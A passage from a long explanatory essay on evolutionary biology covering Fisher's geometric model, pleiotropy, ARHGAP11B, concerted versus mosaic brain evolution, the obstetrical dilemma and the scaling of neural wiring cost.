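The table keeps r the same however many traits there are. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) describes an alternative with better empirical support, in which a mutation changes each trait by the same amount on average, so its total size grows with √n. Additional traits then reduce the chance that a mutation is beneficial even more. A mutation with r = 0.1 in an organism with ten traits would have r = 0.32 in one with a hundred, and its chance of being beneficial would fall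 from 44 to 6 per cent. If r stayed at 0.1, the chance would fall only to 31 per cent.

### Why the smallest mutations aren't the most useful

Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small mutations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that this leaves out genetic drift. Small mutations are more often beneficial, but they bring a smaller advantage, so the beneficial ones are more likely to disappear by chance. The mutations most likely to contribute to adaptation are therefore of intermediate size (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*).

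Suppose that an organism has 1,000 traits and is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, and that a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage. A mutation of size r = 0.001 has a 49 per cent chance of being beneficial, while one of size r = 0.04 has only a 26 per cent chance. But the larger mutation is about 16 times as likely to both be beneficial and spread. Above this size, the harm from side effects starts to outweigh the benefit of a larger change, and a mutation with r = 0.1 is less than half as likely to succeed as one with r = 0.04. The intermediate size most likely to succeed can therefore be quite small, in this case about 4 per cent of the distance to the optimum.

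Kimura considered single steps, but in 1998 H. Allen Orr followed whole adaptive walks and found that step sizes are roughly exponentially distributed, with a few large steps and many small ones. On average, each step is smaller than the one before it by a constant proportion, because a mutation of a given size becomes less likely to help as the organism approaches the optimum. With 1,000 traits and a mutation of size r = 0.1, halving the distance to the optimum cuts the chance of improvement from 6 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. A badly adapted population can therefore benefit from large mutations that would harm a well-adapted one.

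Experiments with microbes fit this mixture of large and small steps. Tenaillon describes a long-running experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, in which some of the mutations that spread changed fitness by as much as 10 per cent. In another experiment, small populations of a virus that carried a harmful mutation recovered through many beneficial mutations with small effects.

### The cost of complexity

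Orr also showed that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. He called this the cost of complexity. A mutation of size r typically moves the organism about r/√n towards or away from the optimum. A beneficial mutation's advantage is roughly proportional to this movement, and so is its chance of surviving drift. The average gain from a new mutation depends on the product of the two, so it falls in proportion to 1/n. It falls further because a smaller share of mutations are beneficial when n is larger. An organism with ten times as many traits should therefore adapt at most a tenth as fast.

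Fisher's model has a single optimum, and a population can always get closer to it, however slowly, if mutations of every size and direction can occur. Hwang and colleagues examined what happens if only a limited set of mutations is available and their effects on the traits add up. A population can then get stuck. Suppose a single trait is 1 unit below its best value. Mutation A raises it by 0.8 and mutation B by 1, so each is beneficial alone, but together they overshoot the optimum by 0.8. A population that gains A first ends up 0.2 units short. Adding B or losing A would then make it less fit, though B alone would have brought it to the optimum. These two mutations create two local peaks, even with only one trait.

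The number of peaks in the model grows exponentially with the number of available mutations. However, Hwang and colleagues found that having more traits doesn't generally make the landscape more rugged. The cost of complexity is therefore a reason to expect a brain to improve slowly, but it isn't evidence that the brain is at a local peak.

### Does every mutation affect every trait?

These calculations assume universal pleiotropy, in which every mutation affects every trait. Biologists disagree about how realistic this is, as Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues (2022) describe in *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects*. Quantitative geneticists have long argued that organisms have too many traits for each to have its own genes, so pleiotropy must be widespread. But studies that disabled genes or traced traits to regions of the genome found that most genes affect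 very few traits and only a small number affect many. These studies could examine only some of an organism's traits and could miss small effects, so they may have undercounted the traits each gene affects.

Pleiotropy can also be modular, with each mutation affecting only the traits in one group. Suppose that an organism's 1,000 traits form a hundred groups of ten, that each mutation has a size of 0.1 and affects one group, and that the organism is badly adapted in only one group, at a distance of 1 from the optimum. A mutation in that group has a 44 per cent chance of helping, compared with 6 per cent if it affected all 1,000 traits. Only one mutation in a hundred falls in that group, so beneficial mutations are rarer overall, at 0.4 per cent. But each gives a far larger advantage, because none of its effect falls on the other 990 traits. If a mutation's chance of spreading is proportional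 to its advantage, the population at first improves about 20 times as fast as it would if every mutation affected all the traits.

This benefit disappears if the organism is slightly maladapted in every group. Each group is then only 0.1 from its optimum, so a mutation of size 0.1 is too large, and its chance of helping falls back to 6 per cent. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* describes a similar model with two groups, in which the share of beneficial mutations depends on how well the affected group already performs. Modularity is therefore most useful when a new way of life has left one part of the body badly adapted and the rest well adapted.

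Pleiotropy can itself evolve. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) simulated populations of small neural networks that reproduced with random mutations. A network's fitness depended on how closely its output matched a target curve. In networks that evolved to match curves with more bends, mutations came to affect only some aspects of the output. This restricted pleiotropy allowed finer adjustment, but selection then had more independent traits to maintain, and harmful mutations reduced the populations' fitness more.

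Networks with different numbers of nodes also reached similar complexity, in Fisher's sense, if they faced the same task. These networks were tiny, with 4 to 19 nodes, but they illustrate why we can't infer n for a brain from its number of neurons. In the model, n is the number of traits that vary independently and matter to selection, and nobody knows how many of these a brain has.

### The side effects of adaptation in fruit flies

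Christodoulaki and colleagues looked for harmful side effects of pleiotropy in living animals without having to list the affected traits. They used populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* that descended from the same wild flies and had evolved separately in hot conditions for 110 generations. The populations' traits had become similar, but different sets of alleles had spread in each. If those alleles had harmful side effects, these should also differ between populations.

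They mixed pairs of these populations in a ratio of about 15 to 85 and kept the mixtures in the same conditions for 29 generations. A fly has two copies of each gene. An allele that came only from the smaller group is rare in the mixture, so most flies that carry it have a single copy. If its harmful side effects are at least partly recessive, meaning weaker in flies with one copy, they should reduce the fitness of its carriers less when the allele is rare than when it is common, and the rare allele should increase in frequency. Such alleles increased in all the mixtures, and more strongly where the two populations differed more. The changes were spread across the genome, which suggests that many loci each had a small harmful effect.

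The estimated costs were well below the advantage that the alleles brought during adaptation. This is good evidence that side effects needn't prevent rapid adaptation, but the method gives only a minimum for the cost. It also can't detect alleles whose side effects were so severe that they never spread. And it assumes that the rare alleles gained because their side effects were masked, but other harmful mutations nearby on the chromosome might have produced some of the same pattern.

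### A moving optimum

Fisher's model assumes a fixed optimum, but real optima move as climates, predators and competitors change. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, found that when the optimum moves steadily, more complex organisms adapt by larger steps. This follows from the cost of complexity. Fewer mutations are beneficial in a complex organism, so the population waits longer for one. During the wait the optimum moves further away, and larger mutations become useful despite their side effects. With 1,000 traits, a mutation of size r = 0.5 is practically certain to be harmful at a distance of 1 from the optimum, but has a 21 per cent chance of being beneficial at a distance of 10.

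Large steps have harmful side effects. In the simulations, many later mutations repaired the side effects of earlier ones, and some moved the trait that had to change in the wrong direction. Populations of complex organisms also went extinct sooner and could tolerate only slower changes in the environment. A large step can therefore be a sign that a lineage had fallen behind its changing environment.

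The way of life of human ancestors changed a great deal, with new foods, tools and social groups. If these changes favoured a much larger cortex, the optimum may have been far enough away for a fairly large mutation to help.

### Complexity gene by gene

*Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) suggests that it makes more sense to ask how complex a gene's effects are than how complex the whole organism is. Yıldırım and James analysed the genomes of wild mice, fruit flies and yeast. The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations are harmful, neutral or beneficial, and how large their effects are. A single gene has too few variants to estimate this distribution, so they used a statistical model to estimate how strongly selection acts against changes in each gene, then grouped genes with similar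 values.

The genes under the strongest selection tended to be more active and to make proteins that interact with more proteins. Other studies have linked both features to pleiotropy. As Fisher's model predicts, mutations in these genes were more harmful on average, and the best-fitting statistical model for the most constrained group included no beneficial mutations.

However, when Yıldırım and James divided the genes into 10 or 15 groups, the rate of adaptation was highest at intermediate levels of constraint in all three species. With four groups, there was no consistent pattern. Models with modular pleiotropy predict this peak, because a mutation that affects very few traits can achieve little, while one that affects very many does too much damage.

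Adaptation was slower in mice and flies than in yeast, as the cost of complexity predicts, but the share of beneficial mutations didn't follow the species' order of complexity. Three species are too few to settle the question. The study supports the idea that complexity varies between genes, but Yıldırım and James inferred pleiotropy from other features of the genes and didn't measure how many traits each gene affects.

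### ARHGAP11B, a large step that succeeded

The gene ARHGAP11B, which only humans have among living species, is one of the best-studied candidates for a large step in human brain evolution. About five million years ago, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, a chance mutation duplicated part of an older gene, ARHGAP11A. The older gene encodes a protein that switches off Rho proteins, which help control the cell's internal skeleton. The partial copy's protein probably did much the same at first.

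Later, one letter of the copy's DNA changed from C to G. Before a cell makes a protein, it copies the gene into RNA and cuts out some stretches. The new letter created an extra cutting site, so the cell now removes 55 more letters. Cells read RNA in groups of three letters, and 55 isn't a multiple of three, so every group after the cut changes. The new protein ends in 47 amino acids that the original doesn't have, and it can no longer switch off Rho proteins. Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the altered gene, which suggests the change happened more than half a million years ago.

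The gene ARHGAP11B affects progenitor cells, which divide in the embryo to produce the neurons of the cortex. One kind, basal progenitors, is especially plentiful in humans, and more of them can produce more neurons. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues introduced ARHGAP11B into the developing cortex of mouse embryos. The number of basal progenitors rose, and in some embryos the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold. The next year the group reconstructed the gene as it had been before one of its bases changed from C to G. That version did not increase the number of basal progenitors, so the duplication that created the gene was not enough on its own.

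The gene also works in primate tissue. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues reported that marmoset fetuses with ARHGAP11B had a larger and more folded cortex, with more neurons in its upper layers. In 2022, Fischer, Heide and colleagues tested the gene in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding it to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, and blocking its function in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level.

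In Fisher's model, a mutation's size is the size of its effect on the organism, so a change of one letter can be a very large step. If this one was both large and beneficial, something must have kept its side effects small. The duplication is a likely reason, since ARHGAP11A still did its original job and left the copy free to change. In the developing cortex, the new gene is also active mainly in progenitor cells, which may confine its effects to a few traits. And rather than changing many traits in random directions, it increases the output of a process that already worked, so the embryo could organise the extra neurons much as it did the others.

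But the experiments don't show how large the step was when it first occurred. They put the modern gene into animals that had never had it, sometimes at unusually high levels of activity. In our ancestors, the gene may have had a weak effect at first and become more important as other mutations increased its activity. The researchers didn't allow the marmosets to be born, so nobody knows how the larger cortex would have affected their lives. In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice with the gene grew up with a larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory. But laboratory mice have plenty of food, and the test didn't measure whether the benefits of the extra brain tissue would outweigh its energy demands in the wild.

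It is also hard to judge how unusual ARHGAP11B's success was. Other duplications and mutations must have altered the brains of early humans, but selection would have removed the harmful ones, so we don't know how many there were. ARHGAP11B shows only that a single mutation can have a large effect on the cortex and still spread to the whole species.

### Variants linked to cognition

Studies of living people have also found many genetic variants with tiny effects. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues compared the genomes of about 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with how long they had spent in education. The typical effect of one copy was less than two weeks of schooling. Jeanne Savage and colleagues found a similar pattern in the intelligence test scores of about 270,000 people.

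Mutations with large effects do occur, but the known ones are mostly harmful. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that rare damaging variants in eight genes had substantial effects on adult cognitive function. This fits Fisher's argument only loosely, because variants that break a gene are much easier to find and interpret than rare ones that improve it, and they aren't a fair sample of all possible large changes.

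Some genetic variants also appear to be pleiotropic, meaning that they affect more than one trait. Savage and colleagues found that variants associated with higher test scores tended to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Alzheimer's disease, but a higher risk of autism. So the side effects go in both directions, and some could help a variant spread.

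These overlaps don't prove that the same mutation affects both traits. Two separate mutations may lie close together and be inherited as a pair. One trait may influence another, as when better-educated people take more care of their health. Richard Border and colleagues showed in 2022 that such correlations can also arise because people with one trait tend to have children with people who have another. The family environment also explains part of the link with education, since the association weakens when researchers compare siblings.

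A variant's fitness depends on all its effects, including those nobody has measured. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* accounts for this with a version of Fisher's model, in which each person is a point in a space of many traits and fitness falls with distance from the optimum. In such a model, a variant that barely changes test scores could still be under strong selection because it affects the heart or the immune system. Even within the brain, regions tend to change size together, so a change that benefits one may harm another.

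Studies of living people can't show how much pleiotropy has limited human intelligence. The most informative variants would be those that greatly improved cognition but did too much harm in other ways, and selection would have removed most of them long before anyone could sequence a genome.

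## Can brain regions evolve separately?

The sizes of brain regions tend to vary together across species, as they do among living people. A monkey with an unusually large brain generally has a large cortex, a large cerebellum and a large thalamus. If a single mechanism in the embryo sets all these sizes, selection for better vision or memory has to enlarge the whole brain, including parts where extra size brings no benefit. But if each region has its own controls, selection can enlarge just the parts an animal needs. Biologists have argued over these two possibilities since 1995, often using the same measurements.

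### Late equals large

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued for a shared mechanism in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995). They analysed the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eaters such as shrews and hedgehogs). The size of the whole brain closely predicted the size of its parts, from the medulla at the base to the forebrain. Willemet (2012), in *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures*, reports that whole-brain size accounted for more than 96 per cent of the variation in the size of the parts. The main exception was the olfactory bulb, which processes smell.

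In larger mammalian brains, the cortex takes up a larger share of the brain and the medulla a smaller one. Finlay and Darlington linked this to neurogenesis, the production of neurons from dividing precursor cells. Neurogenesis ends early in the medulla and late in the cortex, and regions finish in much the same order across mammals. Those that finish late grow disproportionately large in big brains, a pattern called "late equals large".

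A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose two regions each start with 1,000 precursor cells, and every cell divides in two each round. The early region stops after four rounds and the late region after six, and all the cells then become neurons. In a species with a larger brain, the whole schedule is 50% longer.

| | Early region | Late region | Late region's share |
|---|---|---|---|
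| Original schedule | 4 rounds, 16,000 neurons | 6 rounds, 64,000 neurons | 80% |
| Schedule 50 per cent longer | 6 rounds, 64,000 neurons | 9 rounds, 512,000 neurons | 89% |

The early region has grown fourfold and the late region eightfold, though nothing acted on the late region alone. A region that starts with n cells and divides for k rounds has n × 2<sup>k</sup> neurons, and stretching the schedule by a factor s gives it n × 2<sup>sk</sup>. If the early region has E neurons and the late region L, then L/n = (E/n)<sup>1.5</sup> for any value of s, because the late region's six rounds are 1.5 times the early region's four. This relationship is a straight line with a slope of 1.5 on a graph with logarithmic axes, and anatomists find similar lines when they compare the regions of real brains. Real precursor cells often produce one neuron and one new precursor, so regions grow more slowly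 than this, but a longer schedule still enlarges those that finish late the most.

Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for any behavioural ability would most likely enlarge the entire brain except the parts that process smell. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001) suggested that the large cortex could be what Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel, a by-product of growth that animals later put to use.

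### The case for mosaic evolution

Concerted evolution changes all brain regions together, while mosaic evolution changes them separately. In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued that mosaic evolution had been important in mammals. They found that the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex, was about five times as large in primates as in insectivores after accounting for the size of the rest of the brain. Strongly connected regions also tended to change size together, independently of other regions.

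A single schedule for all mammals can't easily explain the fivefold difference. But the difference may reflect only one or a few large changes early in primate history, which later species inherited. It is therefore stronger evidence that the neocortex can evolve separately from the rest of the brain than that it does so often.

Willemet reanalysed data on 376 mammal species. A single factor, essentially brain size, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in 11 brain structures, but the neocortex grew at different rates in different groups. When the core of the brain was ten times as large, the neocortex was about 14 times as large in insectivores and 21 times as large in monkeys and apes.

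Changes in development can enlarge a single region in several ways. In the example above, one extra round of division in the late region would double it and leave the early region unchanged. In *Brain evolution and development*, Montgomery, Mundy and Barton describe a similar delay in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, of parrots and songbirds. Precursor cells there start producing neurons later, so they multiply for longer. In cavefish, a change in the signals that divide up the embryonic brain gives the hypothalamus a different share of the precursor cells. A region can also grow larger if its cells divide faster in the same amount of time.

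Neuron counts are another problem for "late equals large". If a longer schedule expands the neocortex by giving it more neurons, its share of the brain's neurons should rise with its share of the volume. Montgomery and colleagues report that the two shares are uncorrelated, and that the ratio of neocortical to cerebellar neurons is fairly constant across species. The steady ratio alone doesn't settle the question, because the cerebellum also forms over a long period. But primates have far more cortical neurons than rodents with brains of the same size, which a single rule for all mammals doesn't predict.

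### How the same data can support both sides

Even if brain size accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in a region's size, species with the same brain size can differ substantially in that region, because the species in these studies span an enormous range of sizes. Suppose that a region's size varies 10,000-fold across species, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that brain size accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in its logarithm. The remaining 4 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7-fold. At the same brain size, a species one standard deviation above the trend therefore has a region nearly three times as large as a species one standard deviation below it.

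The percentage also depends on which species a researcher includes. If the sizes predicted from the trend varied only tenfold and the scatter stayed the same, brain size would account for about 61 per cent of the variance instead of 96. Finlay and Darlington stressed how closely brains follow the trend, while their critics focused on the departures from it. Willemet quotes the neuroscientist Georg Striedter as saying that concerted evolution "holds most of the time but not always", since most differences between species are within two- to threefold limits. A threefold difference in the size of a region could still matter a great deal to an animal.

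Even a perfect correlation between the sizes of brain regions wouldn't show that development ties them together. An animal gains little from a larger visual cortex if the thalamus can't supply it with more information, so selection may enlarge both through separate mutations. Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, tested this idea in simulated populations. They varied how strongly development linked the parts of a brain and how much each part's usefulness depended on the others. When the parts depended heavily on one another, they stayed fairly similar in size even when development didn't link them at all.

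Recent work often finds both concerted evolution, in which brain regions change together, and mosaic evolution, in which they change separately, in the same animals. *Brain shapes of large-bodied, flightless ratites* notes that the two trends have appeared together within single lineages, and *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (2026) found support for both in a salamander. Size measurements can't show why regions change together, so biologists have turned to genes and breeding experiments.

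### Genes and breeding experiments

If a shared mechanism controls the sizes of brain regions, the same genetic variants should affect many regions. In *Genetic architecture supports mosaic brain evolution and independent brain–body size regulation*, Hager, Lu and colleagues (2012) looked for such variants in about 10,000 mice. They measured seven parts of the brain and found mostly separate genetic influences on each. *The domesticated brain*, a study of chickens, found 18 places in the genome that affected the size of the cerebral hemispheres or the cerebellum, and none that affected both.

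These results are evidence against tight coupling, but they don't rule out weaker coupling, because studies of pleiotropy can miss small effects. Avin and colleagues add that the variants in today's populations may differ from the mutations that changed brains over millions of years. Many of today's variants may be slightly harmful ones that selection hasn't yet removed.

Breeding experiments test more directly whether selection can change one brain region alone. Biologists bred guppies for a large or small telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain, and after four generations they found no change in other regions. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports that relative telencephalon size differed by about 10 per cent between the two groups after five generations. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy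 shoals* (2025), shoals of fish with a larger telencephalon decided sooner how to avoid a model predator, and researchers had found no disadvantage in gut size or reproduction, though one might appear in the wild.

Human evolution seems to have involved changes to the whole brain and changes to particular regions. Montgomery and colleagues describe the gene ASPM, which helps control the division of precursor cells early in brain development. Damage to it causes microcephaly, an unusually small brain with fairly normal proportions, so changes in this gene could alter the size of the whole brain. A human version of a stretch of DNA called HARE5 increases a gene's activity only in the part of the embryo that forms the cortex, and the gene ARHGAP11B also acts mainly there.

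Brain regions can evolve separately, at least to some extent. Their sizes are closely correlated across mammals, probably in part because the regions depend on one another, but nobody knows how much of the correlation comes from this dependence and how much from a shared developmental schedule.

### When a shared schedule helps

A shared schedule can add many unneeded neurons or very few, depending on which region an animal needs to enlarge. In the two-region example, selection could double the late region by lengthening the schedule by about 17 per cent. The early region would also grow, but the whole brain would have only 7 per cent more neurons than if the late region had doubled alone. Doubling the early region would require a schedule 25 per cent longer, and the late region would grow almost threefold. The brain would then have more than twice as many neurons as it needed. The schedule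 is therefore a much greater obstacle to improving an early region like the medulla than a late one like the cortex.

Avin and colleagues also let simulated animals with different degrees of coupling compete. When the parts of the brain depended strongly on one another, animals with coupled brains tended to win, because one mutation could enlarge all the parts together. When the parts were more independent and brain tissue was a moderate burden, separate control usually did better. Coupling became useful again when the burden of the tissue outweighed its benefit, probably because it let the whole brain shrink quickly. Limits on total brain size favoured separate control, since one part could then grow only if another shrank.

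This suggests that evolution can strengthen or weaken the coupling itself. Avin and colleagues report that supporters of concerted evolution once described it as a constraint but now mostly regard it as an adaptation that keeps regions in proportion.

### Facilitated variation

The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart developed a broader version of this idea in their 2005 book *The Plausibility of Life*. Random mutations have nonrandom effects on the body because they act through developmental processes that already work and adjust to local conditions. Kirschner and Gerhart called the result facilitated variation.

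The growth of a limb is one example. If a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels don't each need a matching mutation. Blood vessels grow towards tissue short of oxygen. The embryo makes more nerve cells than it needs, and those that fail to connect to a muscle die. The growing body therefore corrects some of the side effects that usually make large mutations fail in Fisher's geometric model.

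The brain makes similar adjustments. In *Allocating structure to function*, Anderson and Finlay (2014) explain that if a mutation gives one region more neurons, the regions connected to it can also change, because signals from connected neurons help determine which neurons survive and how far they branch. They also suggest that a brain can use a new kind of sensory information without a new circuit designed for it. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues gave mice the gene for a human light-sensitive pigment. After long training, some of the mice could distinguish colours that look the same to ordinary mice, though their ancestors had never had the pigment.

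The most striking evidence comes from ferrets. In most mammals, the visual part of the thalamus relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and the auditory part relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, in which these connections are still forming. They destroyed many of the usual targets of axons from the eye and cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input. Axons from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed their signals to the auditory cortex.

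Cells in that cortex began to respond to light and formed a map of the visual scene. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues showed that many of them responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Neighbouring cells responded best to similar angles, although the map of these angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

The ferrets could also use these signals. Laurie von Melchner and colleagues rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. During training, the light appeared where the normal side of the brain would process it. When the light later appeared where only the rewired side could process it, the ferrets usually went to the light spout. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, which suggests that they had been seeing with it,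 though less sharply than normal.

These experiments show that the cortex can organise itself partly around the input it receives, so a mutation that adds cortex or changes its input doesn't have to specify every connection. But the surgeons changed the input to an existing type of tissue, and it still developed into a six-layered cortex with the usual types of cell. The experiments therefore don't show that development could just as easily produce a different kind of brain.

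### Does the birth canal limit the brain?

The skull also has to pass through the mother's pelvis at birth. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright had narrowed the pelvis while human brains were getting larger. He called this the obstetrical dilemma, and thought human babies are born helpless because they have to leave the womb before their heads grow too large.

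Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a metabolic explanation in 2012. A pregnant woman's energy use rises towards about twice her resting rate, close to the most that people can sustain for months, while the fetus's needs keep increasing. They argued that birth occurs when the mother can no longer meet those needs. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with 40 per cent in a chimpanzee. Dunsworth's team calculated that a baby whose brain had reached 40 per cent could pass through a pelvis about 3 centimetres wider. Anna Warrener and colleagues later found that people with wider hips walked and ran as efficiently as others, which weakens Washburn's reason for a narrow pelvis. But an energy limit doesn't explain why human babies fit so tightly through the pelvis.

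The cliff-edge model, which Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues published in 2016, is one explanation for the tight fit between a baby's head and the mother's pelvis. It assumes that larger babies survive better and that a narrower pelvis has some advantage, such as better support for the internal organs. Fitness then rises as the head becomes larger relative to the pelvis, until the head is too large to pass through and fitness falls abruptly. Because these sizes vary from birth to birth, even the average relative size that gives the highest fitness leaves a small percentage of babies with heads too large to fit. The model can explain why dangerous births persist despite strong selection, but it depends on how much a larger baby or a narrower pelvis helps, which is hard to measure.

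Neither explanation sets a firm limit on adult intelligence, because most human brain growth happens after birth. A lineage could evolve a larger adult brain by extending this growth, although its children would need care and food for longer. A caesarean section avoids the pelvis, so the birth canal doesn't physically limit newborn head size either.

### More of the same, or a new layout

The way brains develop makes it fairly easy for evolution to change the amounts of existing kinds of brain tissue. A longer period of development can enlarge most of the brain, and a local change in cell division can enlarge one region. The growing connections can adjust to either change. Evolution can also give an existing region new input or change how its neurons branch.

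A new layout is harder to evolve. *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution* (D'Aniello, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2019) notes that all vertebrates share a basic brain organisation, though its parts differ greatly in size. This layout forms early in the embryo and guides later development. Growing axons, for example, follow chemical signals that particular regions produce. A mutation that moved a region to an entirely different place could prevent many of these axons from reaching their targets, even if the new arrangement would work well with different wiring. In the cavefish, evolution shifted the boundaries between regions, but the regions themselves remain.

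Layouts other than the mammalian one can work. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and much of the corresponding part of their forebrain consists of clusters of neurons, yet crows and parrots solve some problems as well as apes do. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, so this doesn't show that either group could now switch to the other's layout. It also doesn't show that mammals' inherited layout limits their intelligence, because nobody has specified a better one that would do everything a human brain does. Adding neurons to the existing layout is easier than switching to another, but each new neuron needs connections, which also take up space.

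## The cost of wiring a larger brain

A brain with twice as many neurons usually needs more than twice as much wiring. Besides their axons, neurons have branches called dendrites, which receive signals at contacts called synapses. Axons and dendrites fill more than half of the cortex's grey matter, which also holds the cell bodies. Long axons, many coated in myelin, make up the white matter beneath. One cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axon, according to *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, by Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002).

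### What a connection costs

Each axon takes up space, and its cell has to build the membrane and keep pumping ions across it. A longer axon therefore uses more space, material and energy, and its signals also take longer to arrive. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) adds that an embryo needs more complex rules to guide an axon to a distant target.

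If each of N neurons sent a connection to every other, there would be N(N − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten neurons and 999,000 for a thousand. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes a map of a fruit fly's brain with 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, not counting the weakest. Full connection would take about 16.4 billion, so the map has about one in 6,300 of the possible connections, or about 20 per neuron.

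Suppose each connection has its own wire, all wires are equally thick, and they fill the brain. The number of wires grows as N², where N is the number of neurons, and their average length grows in proportion to the brain's width, L. The brain's volume, L³, is then proportional to N²L, so L is proportional to N and the volume is proportional to N³. Doubling the number of neurons would make the brain eight times as large.

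Real axons branch, so one can reach thousands of targets, but each target still needs a synapse. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports that a baboon has about 1.4 billion cortical neurons in each hemisphere. Connecting every neuron in one hemisphere to every other would take 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> synapses. At a billion per cubic millimetre, these would fill 2 cubic metres, whereas the hemisphere's grey matter occupies 34 cubic centimetres. A large brain therefore has to leave nearly all pairs of neurons unconnected.

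A larger brain also needs faster signals to keep the same timing. If it doubles in length, width and height, signals between the same two areas have twice as far to travel and must go twice as fast. Speed rises with the square root of an axon's diameter if the axon is bare, and roughly in proportion to its diameter if it has myelin. To double its speed, a bare axon would have to be four times as thick. Since it would also be twice as long, it would have 32 times the volume in a brain that has grown only eightfold. A myelinated axon would need about eight times the volume, so it would take up about the same share of the brain as before, but this would leave no room for the extra axons that extra neurons require.

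*Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) found that as brains get larger, from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin, slow, unmyelinated axons to thick, fast, myelinated ones, which also use less energy. Signals in the fastest axons cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Large brains can therefore keep some of their long connections fast, but they can't make every axon that thick.

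### The best share of wire

Thicker axons can lengthen delays, even in a small piece of grey matter. They conduct faster, but they also push everything else apart, so each axon has further to go. Chklovskii and colleagues calculated where these effects balance. If axons and dendrites occupy a share φ of the volume, their equations imply that making every fibre 1 per cent thicker raises the speed by about 0.5 per cent and lengthens the distances by about 2φ/(3 − φ) per cent. Distances grow by 0.31 per cent when φ is 40 per cent, so signals arrive sooner, but by 0.73 per cent when φ is 80 per cent, so signals arrive later. Delays are shortest when φ is 60 per cent.

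They then measured 4,837 cross-sections of cell parts in electron micrographs from three regions of mouse cortex. Wire occupied 59 per cent of the volume in the visual cortex, 62 per cent in the olfactory cortex and 54 per cent in the hippocampus, an average of 58.5 per cent. These figures leave out cell bodies and blood vessels. Including them would put the share between 50 and 66 per cent, depending on whether they count as wire.

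The agreement is striking, but delays change very little near the optimum. By the same equations, a share of 54 per cent makes delays only 0.3 per cent longer than the minimum, and a share of 39 per cent makes them 4 per cent longer. Selection for speed alone could hold the share so close to 60 per cent only if tiny differences in delay affected fitness. Chklovskii and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have optimised some other property that leads to the same share. They also found that a share of 60 per cent allows the most synapses for a given delay and signal strength. A cortex at that point can't add synapses without giving up something, such as speed or the size of its existing synapses.

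### White matter grows faster than grey

Longer distances matter most in the white matter. In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) found that across mammals, white matter volume rises as grey matter volume to the power of about 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 17.

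A simple argument gives a similar exponent. If every cubic millimetre of grey matter sends out the same number of long axons, of the same thickness, the total number of these axons is proportional to the grey matter's volume, G. Their length is proportional to the brain's width, or roughly G<sup>1/3</sup>. The white matter's volume should therefore grow as G × G<sup>1/3</sup>, which is G<sup>4/3</sup>. Zhang and Sejnowski predicted an exponent of 4/3 with a small downward correction.

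Other measurements also give exponents above 1, though not always the same one. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) compared 45 species. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) used magnetic resonance scans of 201 preserved brains.

| Study | Tissue | Exponent | White matter when grey doubles |
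|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | Mammalian cortex | 1.23 | × 2.3 |
| Bush and Allman | Mammalian neocortex | 1.28 | × 2.4 |
| Bush and Allman | Mammalian cerebellum | 1.13 | × 2.2 |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | Rodent cortex | 1.25 | × 2.4 |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | Primate cortex | 1.18 | × 2.3 |
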